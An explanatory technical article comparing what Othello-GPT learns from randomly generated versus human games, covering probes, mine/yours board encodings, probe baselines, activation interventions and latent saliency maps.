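# What board-game models learn from generated games and from human games

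## Games as move sequences, and how to look inside a model trained on them

Players can write down a game of chess or Othello as a list of moves, and a neural network can learn to continue such a list much as a language model learns to continue a text. Researchers use small game models to study whether a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence also forms an internal representation of the situation behind the sequence. This is hard to settle with ordinary language, but in a board game the situation is the position on the board, which a short program can compute exactly from the moves.

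The best-known of these models is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of it on computer-generated games with random legal moves and another on games between people. A classifier recovered the board more accurately from inside the copy trained on random games, while the predictions of the copy trained on human games depended on more squares of the board. It is less clear why the source of the games matters so much. The competing explanations depend on details of the game, the two sets of games and the measuring tools.

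### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, play on an 8 by 8 board. Columns are labelled a to h, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from the top. The standard game starts with four discs in the centre, black on d5 and e4 and white on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every disc trapped this way turns over to the player's colour. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must pass if they have no legal move and may not pass otherwise, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs then wins.

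Rose (2005), in *Othello*, a textbook of the game, illustrates the rules with an opening in which one disc hardly ever rests. Black's f5 traps the white disc on e5 against the black disc on d5. White's f6 traps the same disc diagonally against d4 and turns it back, and so on:

| Move | Player | Square | Discs that turn over | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | black |
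| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | black |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4, f5 | black |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | black |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5, e5 | white |

In six moves e5 has changed colour four times, although neither player moved there, so one has to follow the flips to get its colour right.

The order of the moves matters too. The first five moves of Rose's opening, f5 f6 e6 f4 e3, can be rearranged as e6 f4 e3 f6 f5. Every move is still legal, and Black and White still play on the same squares, but the disc on f5 ends up black instead of white. A method that gave each move a fixed weight and added up the weights would produce the same board for both lists, so it would get one of them wrong. Only occupancy is easy to work out, since a square outside the centre is full if its name appears in the list. Different lists can also lead to the same position, as f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6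 f5 do.

### Predicting the next move

Othello-GPT is a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. It takes the moves so far as input and assigns each token a probability of coming next. Li and colleagues gave it no rules, no board and no indication that some squares are neighbours. The vocabulary has no token for colour or for a forfeited turn, so the input doesn't mark whose move it was either. All this information can still be worked out in principle because, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the moves and the fixed rules together determine a single board after every step.

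The network first replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers, which starts out random and changes during training. Eight layers then update these vectors in sequence. In each layer, eight "attention heads" bring in information from earlier moves, and a mask blocks information from later ones. The vectors that come out of a layer are its activations, so a game of T moves produces 8 × T activation vectors. A final linear step computes the prediction from the top layer's vector for the last move. The whole network has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026).

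Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(actual next move | moves so far) over the training positions. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each move occurs in the training games. The formula doesn't include whether a move is legal or helps to win. Matching the frequencies means spreading probability over the legal moves when the games consist of random legal moves, and favouring the moves people choose when the games are human.

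Both copies still came to predict mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues checked, at each step of games held back from training, whether the model's most probable next move was legal. The error rate was 0.01% for the copy trained on random games and 5.17% for the copy trained on human games, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. This test is lenient because it ignores the probability the model gives to all other moves. Cao and colleagues measured the probability that a model trained on random games would generate an illegal move, averaged over 1,000 games. It stayed low but grew during the game, to 7.1% at move 58.

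To test whether a network could do this well by memorising games, Li and colleagues removed from the random training data every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games. The resulting model still had an error rate of only 0.02% on test games it had never seen. The researchers concede that some of the same boards could still have appeared in training through different move orders, since f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5, for example, lead to the same board. The experiment rules out recall of whole sequences, but it doesn't show what the network computes instead.

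### Where the games come from

Li and colleagues took their human games from two online sources, one with 7,605 games and one with 132,921. They combined these and split them randomly 8:2 into training and validation sets, which leaves about 112,400 games for training. They call this dataset "championship" and assume that the players were trying to win. Their generated dataset, "synthetic", has 20 million training games and 3,796,010 validation games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used both datasets to train other language models.

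The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the generated games. In one sentence they consist of "legal but otherwise random moves". In another they come from uniform sampling of the leaves of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games, in which each leaf is a finished game. If a program chooses each move with equal chance from the legal ones, and there are b₁ legal moves at the first turn, b₂ at the second and so on, then a particular game of T moves has probability 1/(b₁ × b₂ × … × b_T). Games with few choices along the way are therefore more likely than games with many. Uniform leaf sampling makes every finished game equally likely, so the chance of a move is the share of the finished games still possible that follow it. If one of two legal moves leads to a single possible ending and the other to three, random play picks each half the time, while leaf sampling picks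 the second three times out of four.

Neither procedure aims at winning, but leaf sampling would bias the data towards moves that keep many continuations open, and a model could learn that bias. The games were more likely generated by choosing each move at random from the legal ones. Cao and colleagues describe the training data as "uniform-random legal play", and an appendix by Li and colleagues compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, which is a natural standard only if the moves were drawn that way. Exact leaf sampling would also require counting the finished games reachable from each position, which is hardly practical in a tree of this size. This evidence doesn't include a check of the code that generated the games, so move-by-move random play is probable but not established.

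Random games look very different from games between people. Rose's first strategic advice is to take the corners, because a disc in a corner can never be flipped, and to be very wary of the squares diagonally next to them, because playing there tends to give the opponent the corner. A random player is as likely to play on those diagonal squares as on any other legal square. Human players have many such preferences, so many legal but bad moves almost never appear in their games.

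Some generated games come from programs that play to win. Yamana's *Egaroucid Free Training Data* offers Othello games in which the opening moves are random and two programs, Egaroucid and Edax, play the rest. The number of random moves ranges from 8 to 59, with a million games for each setting, so the share of moves played to win can vary almost continuously. For chess, LAION's *Strategic Game Datasets for Enhancing AI Planning* describes 3.2 billion games that the engine Stockfish played against itself at about 2500 Elo (the usual chess rating scale).

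| Source | Generated or human | Random or purposeful |
|---|---|---|
| Random-play games | generated | random |
| Human games | human | purposeful |
| Engine games | generated | purposeful |

The first two rows show the two Othello models of 2022. Their training games differ in who made the moves and whether the moves were played to win, and the random-play model was also trained on about 178 times as many games as the human-game model. Any of these three differences could explain a gap between the models. Engine games help separate the first two, because a program generates them, as with random play, but the moves are played to win, as in human games. Cutting the random-play set down to the size of the human one would remove the difference in quantity.

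The test games need the same care. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) took a model trained on human games and tested it on random legal sequences, which were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. A high legal-move rate on such sequences is harder to reach, and more informative, than the same rate on new human games.

### Probes, baselines and interventions

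The approach began with chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games, with each move written as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. This notation lets researchers test the model without examining its internals. They gave it the beginning of a game and the starting square of the next move, such as f1, where a bishop stood, and it predicted the square the piece would reach. If it predicted g1, it had apparently lost track of which piece was on f1, since bishops do not move sideways. If it predicted g2, it had missed the player's own pawn on that square.

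The model tracked pieces and predicted legal moves accurately when trained on the full 200,000 games, but did worse with smaller sets. Toshniwal and colleagues noted a weakness in their own test: a predicted destination depends on both the model's knowledge of the position and its knowledge of strategy. To address this, they added the names of pieces to some of the training moves, so that they could ask the model where a knight stood rather than where it would go. They did not examine how the network represents this information.

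Li and colleagues looked for the board state in the activations using probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on activation vectors from a finished network whose own weights stay fixed. Here it classifies each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector x by a table of learned weights W and turns the result into three probabilities, softmax(Wx). If it succeeds, the content of the square corresponds to directions in the space of activations and can be recovered with simple weighted sums. A nonlinear probe, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), adds a step in which ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It can find information encoded in more complex ways, but it can also compute part of the board state itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network had already computed it.

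For that reason, a raw error rate means little without a baseline. A probe that predicted "empty" for every square would be wrong about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random, untrained weights, and these were wrong on only 25 to 29% of squares, depending on the layer and the type of probe. An untrained network has learned nothing about Othello, but its activations still contain information about the input moves, which can be used to predict fairly well which squares are full. The relevant measure is therefore how much lower the error rate is for the trained network than for the untrained one. With nonlinear probes, this difference was large for both trained copies, and larger for the copy trained on random games.

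Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present. The network might carry it along and never use it. To find out, one changes the activations in the middle of a computation and watches the prediction, which is what researchers call an intervention. Li and colleagues start from a position B and a target position B′ that differs in a single square, for instance with a black disc on e6 instead of a white one. They then shift the activation vector in small steps, each of size α, in the direction that makes the probe's output fit B′ better:

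x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output and L is its cross-entropy against the target. Li and colleagues repeat this change at each later layer up to the last before reading off the prediction, because a single change in the middle of the network is not enough. In one case they show, the original disc reappeared at the next layer, presumably because that layer still used the unaltered activations of earlier moves.

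If the network uses its representation of the board, it should now predict the legal moves of B′, even though the input moves have not changed. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves of B′ and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones. The unreachable positions are the stricter test because no training game can have contained them.

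Results like these are why researchers speak of a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and rules of the process that produced the training sequences, rather than a long list of surface correlations between moves. The state and the rules need separate evidence, because probes and interventions on single squares mainly test whether the network represents the state. A network could represent most boards well and still apply the rules unreliably in positions unlike those in its training games.

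## What probes read from the two Othello models

The two copies of Othello-GPT differ in how often they predict illegal moves and in how well a probe can read the board from their activations. The copy trained on human games ranked an illegal move first in 5.17% of test positions, compared with 0.01% for the copy trained on random games. Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree to rule out recall, but only for random games. Recall is a more serious concern with human games, because strong players memorize many openings and the same early moves recur in many games.

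An illegal move can come from a wrong board or from badly applied rules. The probes test the first possibility.

### Errors layer by layer

Li and colleagues trained separate probes after each of the eight layers. They paired activation vectors with the true contents of the squares, trained the probes on 80% of the pairs and counted errors on the other 20%. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes put in the wrong class (black, white or empty).

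| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, human games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, human games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
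| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

On a 64-square board, the best nonlinear probe gets about one square wrong per position for the random-game copy (1.7% error at layer 7) and about six for the human-game copy (9.4% at layer 4). Probes on the untrained network get 16 or 17 wrong, so the human-game copy carries a good deal of information about the board, though less accurately than the random-game copy.

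Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so randomness in training the probes can't explain the 7.7-point gap between the two models' best layers. The researchers don't mention retraining the networks for each seed, which would have taken a lot of compute, so the spread probably leaves out variation between networks trained on the same kind of game.

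Probe error differs by only 1.5 points between the two copies after the first layer, but the gap widens at every layer until it reaches 9.7 points at layer 7. The error falls at each layer through the seventh in the copy trained on random games. In the copy trained on human games, it stops falling at layer 4 and is nearly back to its starting level by layer 8.

Both copies can be expected to lose some board information at the end, since the top layer's vector has to yield 60 move probabilities and no longer needs the colour of every disc. The decline starts earlier in the human-game copy, for which there are at least two plausible explanations. Predicting human moves requires estimating which legal moves people prefer, and the later layers may be making these estimates while information about the board fades. Alternatively, the network may have learned a poorer method of working out the flips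 from its much smaller set of games, and this method may add nothing after the fourth layer. Both would produce the same curve, because a probe measures only how much of the board is readable at each layer.

The probe gets six squares wrong on average, yet the network still picks a legal move about 95% of the time. A move is legal if it traps discs along one line, so most errors elsewhere on the board don't affect its legality. The network's top choice also only has to be one of several legal moves. And the probe may miss information that the rest of the network can use.

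Li and colleagues also varied the size of the nonlinear probes and sorted the squares by how long they had been in their current state. Larger probes were more accurate. With moderately sized probes, accuracy was highest for squares that had been in the same state for some time but not very long. The researchers think the network takes a few moves to register a change and later loses some of that information. If so, the average error depends on how often discs flip in the games used for probing, which may well differ between random and human games.

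In the probes, each square has a vector of weights. Li and colleagues projected these vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most, then drew lines between neighbouring squares. The untrained network gave a jumbled version of the board's grid, and the trained copies gave something somewhat closer to the real grid. A probe can pick up this kind of structure from its own training labels, because neighbouring squares tend to have related contents in real games. The partial grid from the untrained network also suggests this explanation, so the pictures are not clear evidence that the trained copies discovered the board's layout from data that don't mark neighbours. Li and colleagues describe no difference in geometry between the two trained copies, so the pictures also do little to explain the gap.

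### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes performed poorly on both models, with error rates of at least 20%. They probably detected little more than which squares were empty. After move t of a full game, 60 − t squares are empty, which averages 30 of 64, or 47%, over the first 59 moves. Always guessing "empty" is therefore wrong about 53% of the time. (Li and colleagues correctly give this error rate as 52.95% in their main text, but as 47% in a footnote.) A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on 47% + 53%/2, or about 73.5%, of squares. The linear probes on the trained models were right on 76 to 80%.

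Li and colleagues concluded that the networks represent the board nonlinearly, but the explanation turned out to be simpler, at least for the copy trained on random games. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron (a single unit within a layer) in layer 5 that responded to discs on two adjacent squares of a diagonal. On odd-numbered moves it responded when the nearer disc was white and the farther one black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Since Black plays the odd moves, the nearer disc always belonged to the opponent and the farther one to the player about to move. This pattern makes it legal to play on the empty square at the near end of the diagonal.

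This suggested that the network might use a relative encoding, in which a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Nanda trained one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both probes were nearly perfect on the middle of the game, and the directions they learned were almost exact opposites.

A little algebra shows why a relative encoding defeats a linear probe that looks for black and white. Let s be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is, and let m be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black when s and m have the same sign, and white otherwise. Suppose the activations contain both numbers and a linear probe forms the score

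a·m + b·s + c

The scores for the two ways of being black, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c. The scores for the two ways of being white also add up to 2c. No choice of a, b and c can therefore make both black cases score higher than both white ones. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to solve the problem, since

ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s)

equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda guesses that the original nonlinear probes learned something of this kind: they read off whose turn it was and whose disc it was, and combined the two.

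In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then tested a single linear probe on all moves, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Its accuracy on 1,000 held-out games reached 99.6% at the best layer. With black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a nonlinear one 98.7%. The new labels made the linear probe more accurate than the nonlinear one had been, so some of the errors in the table above came from the probes rather than the network.

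The paper reports that linear probes on an untrained network are 34 to 37% accurate. This is a poor baseline because it is worse than always guessing "empty" and far below the 71 to 73% that Li and colleagues found. A more useful baseline is 61.8%, the accuracy of guessing the most common content of each square at each move number. The paper's table also lists 90.9% for the relative probe at the point where the network has processed only the latest move and its number. But elsewhere the paper reports that a probe at that point could tell empty from full squares, an easier task, only 76.8% of the time. The row of relative results is probably shifted by one layer, which would affect comparisons between layers but not the best score.

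The relative directions also work for interventions. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + α · d

where d is the direction and α sets the size of the change. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, as in the earlier gradient-based test. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, against 0.12 with the gradient method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. A single addition thus did at least as well as repeated adjustments through a nonlinear probe. This makes it less likely that the earlier success depended on the probe having constructed a board that the network itself did not use.

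All of this evidence comes from the model trained on random games, the only one Nanda used in his post or in his paper with colleagues. His only remark on the human-game model is that it "seems to have a much worse world model", and he reports no experiment of his own on it. He makes the remark while arguing that representing a full board uses a lot of the model's capacity. With two directions per square, the board takes up 128 of the 512 activation dimensions, and a few simple rules of thumb might work almost as well if the training task doesn't reward getting every legal move right.

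The published comparison between the copies therefore uses labels that are known to fit the random-game copy badly and probably fit the human-game copy badly too. The human-game copy also predicts moves for both colours, and its linear error of about 24% is roughly what one would expect if its encoding were relative too. In tests by Nanda and colleagues, changing the labels and using a linear probe reduced the random-game copy's error from 1.3% to 0.4%. Neither the paper nor the post shows how the same change would affect the human-game copy's 9.4% error.

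### How much of the board can be read without flips

Even with the right labels, a probe can be correct about a square for reasons that have little to do with Othello. Most discs keep their colour for at least a while, and an empty square is one that nobody has played on. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes judging probes against how well such simple information alone predicts the board.

The proposal uses two reference points. The floor F is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a restricted description of the input, without access to the network. The ceiling C is the accuracy that the full input allows. Garg calls the difference C − F the headroom, and reports how much of it a probe with accuracy A recovers:

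U = (A − F) / (C − F)

A probe scores 0 if it does only as well as the restricted description alone, 1 if it is perfect, and below 0 if it does worse than the description. In Othello the highest possible score is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

For the floor, Garg built three increasingly detailed descriptions of the game without computing any flips. The simplest contains only the move number and the square's position. The next adds whether someone played on the square within the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square is from the latest move. The most detailed also includes whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. After the moves f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5, for example, this description still lists f5 as Black's, although White flipped that disc by playing f4,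 which trapped it against f6.

Garg applied this to the released random-game copy, using eight positions from each of 1,000 new games of random legal play. Garg used 60% of the games for training, 20% for choosing the layer and type of classifier, and 20% for testing. The table shows the floors and the share of the headroom each probe recovered.

| Information in the description | Floor | Linear probe, black/white | Nonlinear probe, black/white | Linear probe, mine/yours |
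|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 66% | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 80–81% | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The floor of 62% agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by predicting the most common content of each square. The floor of 80% is higher than the accuracy of any probe on the untrained network in the original experiments, so an untrained network was too easy a baseline. About 46% of the squares are empty, and the description identifies all of these. The classifier is right on 64% of the occupied squares, which brings the total to just over 80% (46% + 0.64 × 54%). A probe can improve on this only for discs whose colour depends on flips.

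By this measure, the linear black/white probe provides no evidence that the network computes flips, because its accuracy of 74.5% is below what the record of placed discs gives on its own. Garg also trained linear probes on the record and the activations together. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with black/white labels, but raised it by 18 points, to 98.9%, with relative labels. The random-game copy evidently represents the effect of flips in a form that a linear probe can read when the labels are relative.

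The 45% for the nonlinear probe needs qualifying, as Garg also says, because these probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work. They reached 89.2% accuracy, while Li and colleagues reached 98.3% on the same network, which would be about 91% of the headroom above a floor of 80%. This difference also affects the comparison between the two copies. Garg's nonlinear probe has an error of 10.8% on the random-game copy, which is worse than the 9.4% that Li and colleagues report for the human-game copy. Changing how the probe is trained can produce a gap as large as the one between the networks, so a fair comparison has to use the same kind of probe and the same amount of data for both.

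### Which games the probes were trained on

Garg measured no floor for human games. This matters less if Li and colleagues probed both copies on the same positions, but they don't specify which games they used for each. Their tables contain only one set of results for the untrained network, and they would have needed two if they had probed the copies on different kinds of games. This is weak evidence that they used the same games for both copies, because they may have run the baseline only once.

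If the shared test set consisted of random games, it was full of moves that people almost never make. Some of the human-game copy's 9.4% error would then reflect unfamiliar input, and probes might read its board more accurately on human games. If the set consisted of human games, unfamiliar input would have been much less of a problem for the random-game copy, because random play can produce any legal game. The choice of test would then be a less likely explanation for the gap. With either set, both copies would be measured against the same baseline accuracy, and the random-game copy would close more of the distance between that baseline and perfect accuracy, whatever the baseline was.

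If Li and colleagues instead probed each copy on its own kind of game, the floors could differ. None of the papers by Li, Nanda or Garg and their colleagues reports this measurement, so the direction of any difference can only be inferred. Familiar openings make the early board more predictable from the move number alone, and good players aim for the corners, where discs never flip. Both would raise the floor for human games. Long runs of flips late in a close game would lower it, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

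The consequences can still be worked out. With a ceiling of 1, the formula becomes U = 1 − e/(1 − F), where e is the probe's error rate. For the human-game copy, e is 0.094:

| Assumed floor for human games | Headroom recovered by the human-game copy |
|---|---|
| 47% (always guessing "empty") | 82% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 85% | 37% |

With Garg's floor of 80%, the corresponding value for the random-game copy is about 91%. The human-game copy could not reach that level with any floor, since even a floor of zero gives only 90.6%. A better description of random games could raise their floor and narrow the difference. At a floor of 90%, the random-game copy would drop to 83%, but the human-game copy would come close to this only if nothing simpler than the full rules helped to predict the board in human games, which is very unlikely. Unequal floors can therefore change the size of the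 gap considerably, but probably not its direction, if the probes for the two copies were otherwise comparable.

The missing measurements would take fairly little work. They would involve training linear probes with relative labels on both copies, testing each copy on both random and human games, using the same number of positions throughout, and computing a separate floor for each kind of game. If the human-game copy did much better on human games than on random ones, part of the published gap would come from unfamiliar positions. If it did equally badly on both, the network's representation of the board would be the more likely source.

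## Latent saliency maps and what they show

Probe error rates measure how much of the board a probe can recover on average, but not which discs a particular prediction depends on. To find out, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time in the network's internal representation of the board and recorded the effect on the probability of the predicted move. They plotted the results on a picture of the board, which they call a latent saliency map. It is "latent" because they changed the network's activations and kept the input moves the same.

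### Changing one disc inside the network

To flip a disc, Li and colleagues adjust the activation vector of the last move in small steps until the nonlinear probe, whose weights stay fixed, classifies the disc as the other colour. They do this at a chosen starting layer and again at every later one, because the attention heads keep bringing in the unaltered vectors of earlier moves. In one example, the flipped disc returned to its old colour at the next layer, but after the researchers repeated the change, the network stopped restoring it.

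The choice of starting layer is a compromise. Early layers do not yet represent the board reliably, so changing them does damage. If the changes start too late, the new board can be read from the probe, but too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves. In one version of the paper, starting at layer 5 gave the best results. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, found something similar when he replaced the whole internal board with one from another game. Across about 28,000 replacements, layers 4 and 5 worked best, although his probes were most accurate at layer 6.

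### Which model passed the test

The main evidence that these changes work is the test on 1,000 reachable and 1,000 unreachable positions, in which the average number of errors fell to 0.12 and 0.06 respectively. Li and colleagues do not name the model where they report the test, but it was almost certainly the copy trained on random games. The caption to an example of the test in an appendix identifies that copy. In *Do Large Language models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, the paper's first author, Kenneth Li, also gives the 0.12 for a model with an illegal-move rate of 0.01% and a probe error of 1.7%, which are the figures for the random-game copy.

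The result doesn't depend on how the errors are counted. The figures above compare the N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. Another version of the paper counts every move with a probability above 1/(2N) as predicted, which also accounts for how much probability each move gets. By this count, the errors fell from 2.23 to 0.22 and from 1.76 to 0.18.

The same version shows that the intervention results depend heavily on the probe. When Li and colleagues used linear probes for black and white, which were wrong on more than a fifth of the squares, the interventions left more errors than not intervening. The best nonlinear probe for the human-game copy was wrong on 9.4% of squares, and the paper gives no intervention results for that copy.

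Running the same test on the copy trained on human games wouldn't settle the matter. People almost never play some legal moves, so training on human games does little to make the model rank those moves above illegal ones. The model would make errors on this test even if every intervention worked perfectly.

### From one changed disc to a map

To draw a map, Li and colleagues choose a legal move, usually the model's top prediction, and note its probability p₀. They then go through the squares one by one. For each square s they start from the original activations, flip the disc and note the new probability pₛ of the same move. The saliency of the square is

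S(s) = p₀ − pₛ

A high value means the move becomes much less likely when the disc changes colour. The map includes only occupied squares, according to The Gradient. To draw it, the researchers subtract the board's average from every value and colour high values red and low ones blue.

For example, after the moves f5 f6, Black has discs on d5, e4 and f5, White has discs on d4, e5 and f6, and Black can play c4, d3, e6 or f7. The move to explain is e6, which is legal because the white disc on e5 lies between e6 and Black's disc on e4. The probabilities below come from a hypothetical, perfect model of random play, which gives every legal move the same probability, so p₀ is 0.25.

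| Disc flipped | Black's legal moves afterwards | Probability of e6 | Saliency | Saliency minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5 | c3, c4, d3, f7, g7 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| e4 | d3, f3, f7 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| d5 | c4, c5, c6, e6, f7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| f5 | c4, d3, e6, g5, g6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| f6 | c3, c4, d3, e6 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.09 |
| d4 | e6, f7, g7 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

The two squares that make e6 legal stand out, but three of the others also have nonzero values. Flipping d5 leaves e6 legal but gives Black five legal moves instead of four, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. Even a perfect model based only on the rules therefore has some saliency on squares that don't affect whether the move is legal. Subtracting the average also turns the small positive values for d5 and f5 negative, so a blue square on the map doesn't necessarily make the move less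 likely.

### Squares the maps miss

Some discs matter for a move but still get no saliency. In the opening from Rose's textbook, White plays f4 on the fourth move of the game, trapping e4 against d4 and f5 against f6. Either trap is enough to make the move legal, so f4 stays legal if any one of these four discs changes colour. A map for f4 could therefore show all four as unimportant.

A similar problem arises within a single line of discs. The sixth move of the same game, White's c5, traps the black discs on d5 and e5 against a white disc on f5. Changing d5 to white makes the move illegal, because c5 then has no black disc next to it in that row. Changing e5 to white leaves the move legal, because c5 still traps d5, so e5 gets almost no saliency even though the move flips it.

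Li and colleagues explain both effects by the rules of the game. A line needs an enemy disc next to the new one and a disc of the player's own at the other end, but a move needs only one such line. Flipping one disc at a time therefore detects conditions that must all be met but misses those that can substitute for each other. Flipping pairs would help with moves that use two lines, but a board with 30 discs has 435 pairs, and some moves use three or more lines. They leave the problem for future work.

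They also tried a method that needs less computation and doesn't flip anything. For each square, it measures the match between the direction that would raise a move's probability most steeply and the direction the probe associates with that square. The resulting pictures did not follow the rules of Othello closely. The researchers suspect that the network combines its information about discs in a way that a local slope can't capture.

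### Why the two sets of maps differ

In the random-game copy's maps, saliency is high on the squares that make the predicted move legal and almost always lower elsewhere. In the human-game copy's maps, saliency is also high on most of those squares, but it is high on many others too. Li and colleagues think this makes sense because expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board. They say the human-game copy learned to make strategically good moves rather than learning rules.

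That description goes further than the evidence. The copy trained on human games still picks a legal move about 95% of the time, so it has learned a good deal about the rules, and it was trained to imitate players, not to win. In *Othello-GPT*, slides for a student seminar, Tapken (2024) asks whether the wider saliency could come from favouring edge and corner moves. He doesn't test this, but such a preference can produce wide maps.

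Baldwin built a model suited to this calculation, using 5 million generated games in which the player favours one corner of the board. A player who favours the top-left corner chooses the leftmost legal move in the highest available row 80% of the time, and a random legal move the other 20%. In the position from the table, this player prefers d3, which therefore has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85. If e5 turns black, d3 is still legal, but c3 also becomes legal and the player prefers it. The probability of d3 falls to 0.2/5 = 0.04, so e5 has a saliency of 0.81. Flipping d4 makes d3 illegal and gives a saliency of 0.85, which is only slightly higher.

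These figures are calculated from Baldwin's rule, not measured on his network. They show that a very simple preference, combined with the game's rules, can produce high saliency far from a move's own lines. The copy trained on human games may well use richer features, but wide maps alone don't show that it does. The maps also don't distinguish a disc that makes the predicted move worse from one that makes some other move better.

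Imprecise interventions could also widen the maps. The procedure changes the activations until the probe's output for a disc changes, so errors in the probe affect which activations change and how. Baldwin found this in a network trained on random games, using linear probes that were more than 97% accurate. He flipped a disc in the corner a1, which should not have affected the legal moves. In the network's internal board, the neighboring disc on b2 flipped too, and the network gave a low probability to a move that was still legal. A saliency map for that move would have marked a1 as important. Baldwin can't tell whether the network itself mixes the two squares or the probe had learned to infer one from the other.

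Li and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects by penalizing changes to other squares, but the penalty brought no clear benefit. The average number of errors was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on its strength. The low error counts suggest that side effects rarely matter for the copy trained on random games. Side effects are more likely for the copy trained on human games because its probes are less accurate, but nobody knows how often they occur.

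A network's representation of the board may also be mixed with information about the players. When Baldwin edited his biased network's representation of the favoured corner, the board state read by his probes changed too, even though his probes for the favoured corner were up to 99% accurate. A network trained on human games could similarly mix the board with estimates of playing style or skill. Flipping a disc in the network's representation would then also change what kind of move the network expects, and the saliency map would show the whole effect as coming from that disc.

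The published maps can't show how much each of these causes contributes, because they are selected examples from different game states, and Li and colleagues don't report an average over many positions. A simple summary would be the share of all positive saliency that falls on the squares needed for legality. In the table above, that share is 0.50 out of 0.60, or 83%. A program that knows the rules could compute this share for a perfect random-play model in every position, and both copies could be compared with it.

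Raw saliency values aren't directly comparable between models either, because a move can't lose more probability than it has. With ten legal moves, a model trained on random play gives its top move a probability of about 0.1, while a model trained on human games may give an obvious move far more. Subtracting the average also hides a sign that the interventions are damaging the network's computation. If every intervention did such damage and lowered the top move's probability by a similar amount, the subtraction would remove that shared drop from the map.

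### Testing the maps with real games

A more direct way to separate strategy from probe error is to find two real games whose boards differ in one disc. The two orders of Rose's opening, f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 and e6 f4 e3 f6 f5, lead to boards that differ only on f5, which is white after the first order and black after the second. White can play c5 only if f5 is white.

If the human-game copy is given both lists, the difference in the probability it assigns to c5, or to any other move legal in both positions, shows the effect of the disc on f5 without any probe. Flipping f5 inside the network after the first list should produce the same difference. If the two differences agree over many such pairs, including pairs where the changed disc doesn't affect whether the move is legal, the wide maps reflect what the network does. If the interventions produce much larger effects than the real games, the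 error probably comes from the probes.

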